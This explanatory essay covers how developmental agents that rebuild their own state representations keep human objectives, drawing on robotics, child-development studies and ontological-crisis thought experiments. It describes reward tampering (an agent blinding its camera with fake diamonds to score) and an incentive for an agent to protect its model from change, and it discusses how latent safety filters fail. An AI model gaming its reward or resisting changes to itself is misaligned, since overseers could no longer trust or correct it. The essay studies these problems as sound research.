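# Aligning agents that build their own state representations through development

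## What it means for an agent to build its own state space

A learning agent chooses its actions based on a description of its situation. The variables in that description make up the agent's *state representation*. Engineers usually choose these variables. A chess program uses the positions of the pieces, and a robot vacuum uses the positions of walls and dirt. Other agents start from raw sensor readings and work out their own variables from experience, and some keep replacing those variables as they learn. Much of the research on such agents belongs to developmental robotics, which models the growth of robots' abilities on that of children and animals.

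Agents of this kind raise a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. People state an *objective*, meaning what they want the agent to bring about or avoid, in terms of things like cups, rooms and patients, but the agent predicts and plans using its own variables. Alignment therefore requires a mapping between the two, and a mapping that works today can break when the agent replaces its variables.

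### States that come from the designer

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it five parts:

M = (S, A, p, r, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function p gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward r is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected return, where the return from time t is

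Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Murphy (2024) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning* with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 at the end of a task counts for 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, so a faster policy scores higher. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. If a cup is sliding, a state that records only its position is not Markov, because the cup's next position also depends on its velocity.

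The definition doesn't specify where the states come from. In practice, as the 2018 framework paper *Open-Ended Learning* points out, a human designer generally chooses them with a particular task in mind. Murphy starts from a more general picture with three separate quantities: the state of the world wₜ, the observation oₜ that reaches the agent, and the agent's internal state zₜ, which the agent updates from its last state, its last action and the new observation. The MDP is the special case in which all three are the same, an assumption hidden by the single symbol sₜ. Under that assumption, a reward on the agent's state is also a reward on the world, so the question of what the reward refers to doesn't arise. Without it, the two rewards can differ. For example, one camera image of a door may match many doors in a building, and a reward that depends on zₜ can reflect only how the agent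 has interpreted the image.

### Agents that start without them

Researchers wanted agents to do without the designer's states before the present interest in alignment. In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) had a learning program control a simulated robot with 29 sensors and two motor signals, without telling it what any of them meant. Most of the sensors measured distance (one was stuck at 0.2), one tracked the battery, and four formed a compass. The program moved the robot at random, grouped sensors whose values behaved alike, found which features it could control, and built a map of discrete places and the paths between them. They argued that raw readings are at the wrong level of abstraction for describing a world's overall structure, and that the agent has to discover or invent "places" for itself.

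Weng, McClelland and colleagues turned this into a general programme in their short 2001 article, *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*. They wrote that in ordinary engineering, a human understands the task and designs a representation for it, and machine learning only adjusts parameters inside that representation. A developmental program has to generate representations for tasks its programmer has never heard of, because the robot's future owners will choose the tasks. Their robot, SAIL, explored while a human sitter pressed a "good" or "bad" button.

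Those buttons convey a human objective, but with little detail. The robot receives a number and has to work out which aspect of its situation earned it. Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2020), in *DREAM Architecture*, count this among the main difficulties of the field. In an ordinary MDP, the designer specifies both the size of the reward and the state it belongs to. A developing robot receives only the size and must build a set of states that accounts for the rewards it has seen.

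Doncieux and colleagues describe such a robot as three loops that run at different speeds. The operational loop carries out a known policy. The learning loop looks for a better policy while the states and actions stay fixed. The slowest loop changes the states and actions themselves, a process they call *redescription*, after the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith's account of how children re-encode what they already know. Redescription starts from the raw flow of sensor and motor values, which they already count as a representation, so every later format is a transformation of an earlier one. This helps alignment a little, because there is always an old format from which someone could try to carry the objective over.

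In *open-ended learning*, an agent keeps acquiring goals and skills without an assigned task. Doncieux and colleagues ask in particular that the designer know neither the task nor the surroundings in advance, and that experience carry over from one learning session to the next. Since such an agent may go a long time without outside reward, it needs *intrinsic motivation*, a learning signal that it produces itself, such as novelty, surprise or growing competence. The agent's actions also develop along with its states. An *option* is a learned skill, defined by where it can start, how the agent acts and when it ends. Once a robot has mastered "grasp the handle" as an option, a higher level of planning can treat it as one action and build further skills from it.

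### A robot that must not spill

Suppose a robot is told to carry a cup of coffee across a kitchen without spilling it. At first its states are camera images. If each image is grey and 64 by 64 pixels, a state is a list of 4,096 brightness values. Later the robot learns to pick out objects, and a state shrinks to a short list of where the cup is, how far it tilts and where the table ends. Later still, only one distinction turns out to matter for planning deliveries, and the robot sorts everything into two states, which an observer might label "safe" and "spilled".

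Each step is an *abstraction*, a mapping that treats many detailed states as one. Vast numbers of images show a cup in the same place at the same tilt, and many places and tilts count as safe. The steps also change the robot's *ontology*, the kinds of things and states that its world model contains. The first model contains pixels but no cups, and the last no longer contains pixels or tilts. *Grounding*, the link from an internal state to the set of real situations it stands for, still connects the last model to the kitchen. The observer uses the word "safe", but the robot has only a state 1 and a state 2, and their meaning depends on which real situations put the robot into each one.

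Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built something close to this in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A spill is very hard to express in the positions and distances that engineers normally use as states, so the researchers trained a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. They then trained a classifier to recognise failure in the model's *latent*, the compressed internal state it computes from camera images.

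Suppose people want the coffee to stay in the cup and say so correctly. They still have to define "do not spill" in terms of the robot's input, its internal model, or a detailed description of the world that the designer keeps. This problem is different from a badly written objective, such as one that rewards a level cup when people care about a dry floor, because that objective fails even if the robot never changes its states. It is also different from the robot learning a wrong goal in training despite a correct reward.

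### Attaching the objective to the input

A person can watch the robot and press the "bad" button when coffee hits the floor, or a program can check every camera image for a brown puddle and give reward when it finds none. This is attractive for a developing agent because the camera delivers the same kind of image however often the robot rebuilds its states. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) notes more generally that the possible sequences of sensor readings stay the same when the rest of the agent's ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, uses this approach and maximises whatever arrives on its reward channel.

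De Blanc still found the approach unsatisfactory. People care about changes in the environment, and the signal is only a proxy for those changes. For example, a camera pointed at the ceiling shows no puddle even if the puddle is still on the floor.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as tampering with the input of the reward function. The agent changes how the signal relates to the relevant features of the world, beyond what the designer intended. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area, and can also collect fake diamonds that stick to its own lens. It scores highest by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal. A robot that steers by the same camera has some reason not to do this, because it loses useful information when it blinds itself,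 but that reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera.

They also show that if a task can be done in some fixed, non-random way, then some reward function that can read the entire history of observations and actions avoids the problem. The function they construct rewards the agent only while it follows that one way. They admit that anyone who could write such a function could more easily have programmed the behaviour directly.

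### Attaching it to the agent's model

Everitt and colleagues then consider Bill Hibbard's proposal to make the reward depend on the agent's *belief state*, its running summary of how the world probably is. With this reward, the robot no longer gains anything by looking away. If it saw coffee on the floor a moment ago, a decent model still includes the spill after the camera turns to the ceiling.

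The drawback is that the objective is now defined in terms of the agent's own representation, so a change in that representation can change what is rewarded. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a two-number belief state, which can be applied to the cup. Let (0.9, 0.1) mean 90 per cent confidence that the cup is safe, and let the reward equal the first number. After further training, the model happens to store its beliefs in the opposite order, though nothing in the kitchen has changed and nobody has tampered with anything. The same confidence that the cup is safe is now stored as (0.1, 0.9) and earns 0.1, while 90 per cent confidence in a spill earns 0.9.

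An agent that plans ahead using its current reward function may therefore have reason to protect its model from any change, which would stop a developing robot from developing further. Everitt and colleagues describe a design that removes this incentive by having the agent plan as if its current model would keep choosing its actions. The reward function must still interpret the belief states correctly, whatever format they take.

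Swapped numbers are a milder problem, because both models still have the same two states. De Blanc's "ontological crisis" is more serious, because the new model may contain no counterpart of the thing the goal was about. He also noticed a more ordinary obstacle, which is that programmers have to understand states to assign values to them by hand, and they may not understand an ontology that the agent learned for itself.

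An abstraction can cause harm even if its states and their labels never change. Suppose the robot's list of positions and tilts leaves out how full the cup is. A tilt of twenty degrees is harmless when the cup is half full but spills coffee when it is full, and the robot represents both cases with the same state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call the set of real states that share one latent value its *fiber*. A safety filter checks each proposed action and can overrule it. If the filter reads only the latent value and the action, it must treat that action the same way for every state in the fiber. When the action is safe in some of those states and unsafe in others, the filter will be wrong about at least one of them, either allowing a spill or blocking a harmless movement. A better classifier that uses the same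 latent value cannot fix this, because the value does not distinguish between those states.

Training on prediction alone can't ensure that the model retains how full the cup is. Mootz and colleagues cite work in which an encoder, the part of a world model that turns observations into latents, meets its prediction target while discarding information needed for control. They had more success with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. In their visual navigation task, it refused fewer safe actions than the two designs that used the world model's own latent. But a second encoder can recover information that the first one dropped only if the observations contain it. If the cup is opaque and the camera sees it from the side, no encoder can recover how full it is.

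The world model can also make wrong predictions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that because latent safety filters learn to judge safety from futures the world model predicts, its errors can spread into those judgements. Nakamura and colleagues' controller still cut safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy trained by imitation. But they note that, even with perfect optimisation, such a method could promise only that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

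### Attaching it to the designer's own description

The designer can instead keep a description of the world separate from the agent's and use it to define the objective. In a formal model, the most detailed description of this kind is the *base state space*. For the cup, it might list the position of every drop of coffee, and "spilled" would mean that at least one drop is outside the cup. The robot can then rebuild its states every night without changing the definition.

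Ordinary MDP theory assumes, as Everitt and colleagues put it, that the designer can assign a reward to each state so that maximising reward gets the task done. This can be true in a simulator. For example, Nakamura and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, and used the car's true position to label every camera image as a failure or not.

Nobody has the list of drops for a kitchen. For an agent that acts in the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest, the state may have to be that of the entire universe as physics describes it, which no designer will write down and no robot will observe. The objective is still meaningful on paper, but the robot acts on its own states, so it needs a translation from the designer's terms into those states, and a new translation each time the states are rebuilt. An error in the translation does as much harm as an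 error in the objective, and checking the designer's correct definition won't reveal it.

People usually have only a set of examples. Mootz and colleagues discuss mathematical safety guarantees that require the true state, but observe that in practice there are only logged transitions, each labelled safe or unsafe by its outcome. Such a log samples the designer's description at a limited number of points. A developing agent needs labels that are attached to recorded events rather than internal states, and the log provides them. An engineer can therefore feed the old recordings through a new encoder and train or test the robot's idea of a spill afresh. But the labels cover only what somebody recorded, so if every recording shows coffee on a pale floor, they give little guidance about a spill on a dark one.

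## Studies of children whose understanding of a task is rebuilt

The robot designers borrowed the term redescription from Karmiloff-Smith, who explained her theory of it most fully in her 1992 book *Beyond Modularity*. Her later summary, *Précis of Beyond Modularity* (1994), defines *representational redescription* as the process by which information already in a mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that mind. Her experiments are useful here because an adult sets a task in plain words, and the task stays the same while the child's understanding of it changes.

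### From doing to knowing

Karmiloff-Smith's theory has four levels, which the book calls implicit, E1, E2 and E3. She had already defined them under slightly different names in *From Meta-Processes to Conscious Access* (1986). At the implicit level, knowledge is a procedure that a child can carry out only as a whole. The child can't take out one step and use it elsewhere, and if two procedures share a step, nothing in the child's mind records that they do.

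At level E1, the child has a second version of the same knowledge, still in its original code (spatial or bodily, for example), but with parts that other mental processes can access and compare. The child doesn't have conscious access to it until E2. At E3, the knowledge is also translated into an abstract code that links what the child knows in different forms, which makes the knowledge easy to put into words.

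Each new version leaves out some detail. Karmiloff-Smith compares this to an early AI program for picture puzzles, whose description of a picture as shapes no longer contained its points and lines. The kitchen robot in the previous section lost detail in the same way when it went from representing pixels to representing cups. But the child keeps the old procedure and can still use it. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* describes the result as an array of levels from which the child can pick the one that suits a task.

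Learning then passes through three phases. In phase 1, external feedback shapes the child's behaviour until it is right. In phase 2, the child largely ignores that feedback, works on the internal representation, and may make new mistakes. In phase 3, the child combines the feedback with the internal representation and gets things right again. The phases aren't tied to age, and a child can be in phase 1 for one word and phase 3 for another.

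Karmiloff-Smith's most unusual claim is that a period of stable success prompts the mind to start reorganising, a process she calls redescription. She accepts that failure changes behaviour and helps to build the first procedure, but argues that it can't be the only cause of change, because children keep changing after they get something right. *Representational Redescription and the Development of Cognitive Flexibility* (Spensley, 1995) gives one of Karmiloff-Smith's examples, in which children who correctly say "went" later say "goed" before returning to "went".

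If she is right, a learner's representation may start to change just after the learner has passed a test. Passing the same test again later would not show that the representation had stayed the same, because behaviour in phases 1 and 3 can be identical. However, Spensley points out that spontaneous dips in performance are the only evidence for this three-phase pattern, and that they are rare. The evidence for the pattern therefore comes from only a few tasks.

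### Balancing blocks

The best-known of these tasks comes from a study that Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder published in 1974, before the theory existed. Karmiloff-Smith's *Thinking Developmentally from Constructivism to Neuroconstructivism* reprints it. They asked children at a school in Geneva to balance blocks across a narrow metal bar. Some blocks had their weight spread evenly and balanced at the middle. Others were heavier at one end, because of either a second block visibly glued on top or metal hidden inside. One block could not balance without a counterweight.

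The children were between four and a half and nine and a half years old. The paper reports 67 of them but seems to count some twice, since 44 took part in the first phase and 23 of those came back about a year later. At first the children chose the order of the blocks themselves. On the second visit they also had to leave one block balanced and place another in front of it that looked similar but balanced at a different point. The experimenters guessed what a child believed and chose the next block to test the guess, rather than following a fixed sequence of problems. This works well for following one child's thinking, but it doesn't produce comparable scores, and Spensley notes that neither the original paper nor Karmiloff-Smith's later retelling gives any.

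Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues (2012) summarise the results by age in *Children Balance Theories and Evidence in Exploration, Explanation, and Learning*. Children under six worked by trial and error, and after several attempts they did equally well with even and uneven blocks. At around six, children came to believe that a block balances at its middle. They placed the even blocks correctly first time but failed with the uneven ones, even after many tries. Children of seven and eight took the weight into account and were likely to succeed with both.

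Spensley reports that, in Karmiloff-Smith's later account, children in the middle group declared the uneven blocks impossible to balance. They kept trying to balance them at the middle, even when the experimenter left an identical block balanced off-centre on the bar. When they closed their eyes, they went back to working by feel and succeeded. So they still had the older skill but didn't use it while they could see the block.

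The adult's request and the test of success were the same for every age. The six-year-olds had gained a general rule, whereas younger children treated each block as a separate problem. Their scores alone, however, would have suggested that the six-year-olds had got worse. The rule described a block by its length and left out where its weight lay. It therefore did not distinguish two blocks of equal length that balanced at different points, just as a robot that recorded only position and tilt could not distinguish a full cup from a half-full one.

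### Repeating the block study

Spensley repeated the task with 30 English children aged 4 years 3 months to 8 years 3 months. The table gives the percentage of each age group that balanced each of four small blocks.

| Age | Even weight | Slight hidden weight | Visible weight | Heavy hidden weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | 83 | 33 | 17 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 63 |
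| 7 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Performance does dip, but at five rather than six. The size of the dip is hard to trust. No group had more than eight children, and Spensley changed the procedure between ages. Four-year-olds used a bar more than twice as wide, which made balancing easier, and some of the five-year-olds soon lost interest. Her observations of the children are better evidence than the percentages. Several five-year-olds repeatedly tried to find the exact middle of an uneven block, then gave up.

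The theory's account of early success has less support. Children in phase 1 should balance every block by feel and spend about the same time on each, but only one of the five four-year-olds balanced all the small blocks. Four-year-olds also tended to start at the middle, and they took longer the further the balance point was from it. Bonawitz and colleagues similarly found that children of four and five put the block at its centre in 69 per cent of their first trials. The 1974 paper itself described an early preference for the middle, and it listed seven patterns of action, whereas the later theory has three phases. *The development of children's ability to balance objects* supports the model overall but also reports more varied behaviour and proposes additional levels.

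Older children don't all fit the theory neatly either. Bonawitz and colleagues gave 95 six- and seven-year-olds three lopsided blocks to place, and took hold of each block before the child could see whether it balanced. Thirty-two children always chose the middle and 28 always chose a point nearer the heavy end. The remaining 35 were inconsistent.

The researchers then showed the 60 consistent children a block that a hidden magnet made seem to balance either at its middle or nearer its heavy end. After a minute of play, each child placed one more block. Of the 30 children who had seen their belief contradicted, 11 changed where they put it, compared with one of the other 30. In further experiments, children revised their predictions after a surprising result only when there was no magnet to explain it. A learner can therefore keep a rule despite a counterexample if there is another way to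 explain it, which also makes it difficult to correct a learner with a handful of examples.

Spensley also doubted that success is the trigger. One of the four-year-olds she studied, Remee, had fallen into a bored routine of putting a block on the bar and letting it drop. Then one fall sounded softer than the others. He slowed down, placed the block too far the other way, and balanced it on the next try. He failed with the following block, so he hadn't learned a general rule. Spensley suggests that surprise may prompt a learner to encode a situation afresh, though one boy is thin evidence for that. Her objection still matters, because nobody can predict when a representation will change without knowing what triggers it.

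### Drawing things that do not exist

Drawing tasks let researchers look for redescription without waiting for performance to fall. In *Constraints on Representational Change*, Karmiloff-Smith (1990) asked 54 children between 4 and 11 to draw a house and then a house "that does not exist", and to do the same for a man and an animal. The second request in each pair makes the child alter a routine that normally runs automatically.

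Children aged four to six left parts out of their drawings or changed the parts' size and shape. Those aged eight to ten also moved or turned parts and added parts from other kinds of things. *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior* describes a house with oval windows or no door as a change within the usual drawing, and a house with wings or a man with a horse's legs as a change that brings in something from outside it.

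Karmiloff-Smith took this as evidence that a young child draws by following a fixed list of steps, which the child can cut short but can't change in the middle. In a smaller test, she asked eight five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads, and seven could not. They could draw a house with wings, and she argued that this was because the wings can be added after the house is finished.

Spensley checked the claim by recording the order in which 28 children, aged from four to nine, drew each part of a man. Halfway through one drawing, she knocked a jar of pens to the floor and asked the child to help pick them up. Every child she interrupted resumed where they had stopped. When she asked for a man with a beard, all but two drew the beard along with the face, though children following a fixed list would have had to add it at the end. Only three of the 28 drew the parts common to all their pictures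 in the same order each time.

She did find the same age difference in the changes that children thought of themselves. But when she told 15 other children, aged four to six, exactly what kind of change to make, 14 managed every kind, including extra heads and misplaced legs. Ten children took an average of 99.7 seconds to copy a two-headed man and 98.9 seconds to copy a man with a hat and bow tie, so the second head posed no special difficulty. The younger children in the original study may have lacked ideas or been unsure what the adult wanted.

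According to Spensley, Karmiloff-Smith accepted these points about drawing. She thought drawing was an awkward case because the marks on the paper show a child where to resume, and she still believed that early knowledge in general has a fixed order. Spensley and Taylor (1999) published the challenge in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, and *Development of graphic formulas for the depiction of familiar objects* also rejects the idea of a rigid procedure. In their review, *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*, Picard and Vinter (2005) conclude that flexibility grows with age, but that the wording of the request matters and the fixed order is weaker than Karmiloff-Smith supposed, although experiments on the order have produced conflicting results.

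It can also be hard to tell from a drawing whether a child has done what an adult asked, whereas an adult can easily see whether a block stays on a bar or falls. Nine of the children in Spensley's first experiment, when asked to draw a man "that does not exist", drew one who looked quite ordinary. One five-year-old boy explained that his was Jason Donovan, a real pop singer. Another said that it was sunny and his man wasn't smiling. Without those explanations, an adult could not have distinguished a child who had ignored the request from one who had understood it in his own way.

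### What happened to the goal

The six-year-olds seem to have understood what the experimenter wanted. They saw the uneven blocks fall, tried again, and said the blocks were impossible to balance. They were using a wrong rule for balancing a block, but they could still tell whether it had balanced. The study is therefore good evidence that a new representation can make a learner lose a skill it already had, but much weaker evidence that it can change what the learner is trying to do.

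Some children did pursue other goals. The two youngest of the five toddlers in the 1974 study soon decided that the point was to make a loud noise with the falling blocks. Some children aged four to six balanced a block and then kept trying it in other positions, as if learning about the block had replaced the task. But the toddlers had been distracted before they had any skill to redescribe, and the older children were exploring to learn how to balance, so neither case shows a goal losing its meaning because the terms in which the child understood it were replaced.

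No experiment here measured how a child stores a goal such as "balanced". Researchers inferred representations from what the children did and said, and *Children's gestures and learning about balance* adds evidence from their hand movements. This inference is open to dispute. Carassa and Tirassa argue that Karmiloff-Smith's model describes how a person uses knowledge, not how the mind represents it. The children who succeeded with their eyes closed fit either view, because they may have switched from a new representation to an old one, or they may have had the same knowledge throughout and used different parts of it.

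In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland recalls that Karmiloff-Smith doubted whether the neural networks of her time did anything like redescription. She thought they captured only the implicit learning of regularities and missed the later phase in which knowledge becomes flexible and conscious. A robot's designer can choose when redescription happens, for instance after a failure or at fixed intervals, so a robot need not follow the order she proposed for children, even if the designer uses her term.

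## Thought experiments on moving a goal from an old world model to a new one

In a thought experiment, unlike in a study of children, the author writes down the goal, so a reader can follow exactly what happens to it when the world model changes.

De Blanc began the formal discussion in 2011. He considered an agent with a *utility function*, which gives each state a number for how desirable it is. The function covers only the states of one model. If the agent comes to believe a different model, the function has no values for the new states, and the agent can't plan until those states have values. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If its makers replace its classical physics with quantum physics, the new model may not refer to atoms at all.

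People go through something similar. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to work out which aims still make sense.

### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state.

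Call the old model O₀, the new model O₁ and the utility function U. De Blanc looks for a map φ from O₁ to O₀ and uses U∘φ as the new utility function. In other words, to value a new state, the agent translates it into old terms and looks up the answer. The map is stochastic, which means that it can spread one new state over several old ones. The new state's utility is then an average over the old states o:

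U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U(o)

He wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are nearly the same, φ should pair their states nearly one to one. To find such a map, he introduces a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse. He chooses the two maps together so that each model can simulate the other. For instance, the agent should be able to predict the result of moving left in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the old model's prediction, and translating back. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should approximate T₁ˣ.

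De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same, and large when q gives a low probability to something that is common under p. If q rules out something that p allows, it is infinite. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then picks φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

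Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the two sensor terms, which gives the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. The version above follows his explanation in words.)

In a forum discussion that year, titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, since swapping p and q changes the result. De Blanc always puts a model's own matrix first, as the true distribution, but he doesn't defend the choice. Another reader thought it was too early for any specific algorithm while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remained open.

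The formula doesn't include the utility function, so the map is the same whatever people want, and it preserves what helps to predict sensor readings. If exchanging two old states leaves all the old matrices unchanged, then exchanging them in φ and φ⁻¹ also leaves the score unchanged, even if people value only one of the two states.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it pushes against an end wall. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The right end has utility 1 and the other cells have 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

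His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs produced the following φ, in which each column shows how one new cell translates into old cells.

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The goal carries over exactly, and the agent still heads for the right end.

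De Blanc stops there, but the example used a goal that was easy to transfer. If the agent had wanted to be in old cell 2, the old utilities (0, 1, 0, 0) would become (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the new middle cell would be worth about half as much as the target.

This changes the agent's behaviour. If it adds up utility over time, it has to keep stepping out of cell 2 and back, because it can stand still only at the ends. In the old corridor, it could step to either side and average 0.5 per move. In the new one, it averages about 0.75 by alternating between cells 2 and 3, but only 0.5 by alternating between cells 2 and 1. It now prefers the middle to the end, which was not part of the original goal.

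The difference comes from the sensor readings. Each end has its own reading in both corridors, so old cell 4 matches new cell 5. The inner cells all give the same reading, so only their distances from the ends distinguish them. For example, old cell 2 is one step from the left end and two from the right. New cell 3 is two steps from both ends, and no old cell matches that, so the map splits it between two old cells.

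In the old corridor, cell 2 was both next to the left end and as near to the middle as the agent could get. In the new corridor, cell 2 is still next to the end, but cell 3 is in the middle. A person would wonder whether they had cared about being next to the end or being near the middle, and they couldn't work that out from the two models.

Some goals that involve the inner cells do carry over to the new model. "Stay away from both ends" gives each inner cell a utility of 1, apart from a rounding error. "The further right, the better" has utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the old model and 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3 in the new one, which keeps the order.

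De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end cells, but new cell 3 returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as cell 2 (0.360) or cell 4 (0.355). An engineer could use this round trip to flag states whose translated values are unreliable, though the check would miss a map that consistently confused two states.

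The search also found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change improves. An agent that settled on a worse map could derive a different goal from the same pair of models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally practical for large models. It also requires a finite set of states and a fixed set of actions and sensor readings, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. The kitchen robot would run into both problems, because its latent values are continuous and, once it has learned "grasp the handle" as an option, that single action takes as long as many of the old ones combined.

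### An agent that wants diamonds

The new corridor still has cells and ends, but in the problem Yudkowsky (2015) posed in *Diamond maximizer*, the new model may contain nothing so familiar. He asked how to program an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined briefly as carbon atoms each bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Human values are far more complicated, so if even this goal is hard to specify, complexity can't be the only obstacle.

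*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the website Yudkowsky started, works through one failed attempt. It starts with AIXI, whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its sensor readings. A program might predict a webcam's images perfectly without storing diamonds in any form a person could find, so nobody can write a function that counts the diamonds.

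The programmers therefore restrict the agent's hypotheses. They know about atoms but not nuclei, so the agent can represent only universes of classical atoms. Each atom is an object with a type (carbon is type 6) and a list of the other atoms it is bonded to. To measure diamond, the agent counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6.

Then the agent runs in the real universe and sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls the task of reconnecting the goal to the new world model the *utility rebinding* problem.

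This agent can't do it, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent then tries to make diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer, but it is unclear what it would do. In effect, it cares only about diamond made from indivisible carbon atoms, because it would act the same way if it believed in other universes but valued them all equally.

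De Blanc's U∘φ is a candidate formula for rebinding, although it applies only to small finite models, so Arbital's claim that nobody had even a candidate is slightly unfair.

The problem can arise without new physics, because people might know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the agent's model. According to Arbital, this is likely to happen much earlier than a discovery of new physics, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent the same diamonds. The same problem arises when a robot changes how it represents its cups. Later proposals, including model-based utility functions and eliciting latent knowledge, are attempts to refer to the right things inside a model that nobody can yet interpret.

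### Carbon-14 and other borderline cases

Suppose the rebinding succeeds, and "type 6" becomes "a nucleus with six protons". Most carbon nuclei also have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds but weighs more and slowly decays into nitrogen. The old model had no neutrons, so the old goal doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

The definition in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14. But Yudkowsky could add that clause because he knew about neutrons, and the programmers in the story don't. A method like de Blanc's would classify carbon-14 by finding the old state it most resembles in its behaviour. A jeweller might accept the result, but someone who wanted the diamonds to last for a million years might not, because carbon-14 decays. Moving the goal to the new model therefore requires a value judgement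 about what the diamonds are for, as well as a translation.

Arbital draws a parallel with people who care about "persons" but may never have had to decide which parts of a mind matter. Once they describe minds in terms of brain regions and abilities, they find that chimpanzees have some of the relevant parts and lack others. If they redefine "person" in those terms, they also decide how much chimpanzees count.

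Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) offers a way to state goals without first deciding what the world is made of. It assigns values directly to events that an agent can think about, so the agent can value events involving tables as directly as events involving quarks. The values must be coherent, meaning an event's value equals the average value of the cases it divides into, weighted by their probabilities.

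An agent that learned about isotopes could therefore keep its old value for carbon and divide it among them. But only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14. If carbon as a whole has a value of 1, changing carbon-14's value from 0 to 1 would change the average by only about a trillionth, so coherence puts almost no constraint on carbon-14's value. A reviewer writing below the essay accepts that the ontology problem is real, but objects that Demski hasn't specified the language in which the agent would describe events or how observations would change their values.

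The agent could instead ask its programmers about carbon-14. Its goal then has to refer to the programmers, and that reference can fail in the same way. If the agent's definition says that programmers consist of classical atoms, it will find no programmers in a quantum universe.

A commenter on Arbital replied that nobody should define a programmer like this. An agent would learn what the word means from its perceptions, and could apply the same method again after its model of physics changed. The commenter blamed the whole difficulty on a toy example so simple that it tempts people to write the definition by hand. This is persuasive for a kitchen robot with a help button, which can reach a person without a theory of what people consist of. But the robot would treat whoever answers the button as its programmer. If its makers also want it to recognise the right people through a new camera,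 they need a description of those people that still applies after its model changes.

### Whether an agent can abandon its ontology

One objection is that the diamond agent never has an ontological crisis. If designers write an agent's beliefs and utilities in the same ontology, the agent can never leave that ontology. When it meets surprising evidence, it will either be confused or explain the evidence in the old terms. In both cases the utility function still covers every state the agent can represent, so there is nothing to translate. At worst, the function no longer matches the world as its designers intended.

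The objection is right about the diamond agent, which never stops believing in classical atoms. But that doesn't help anyone who wanted diamonds, because the agent's goal concerns a universe that doesn't exist.

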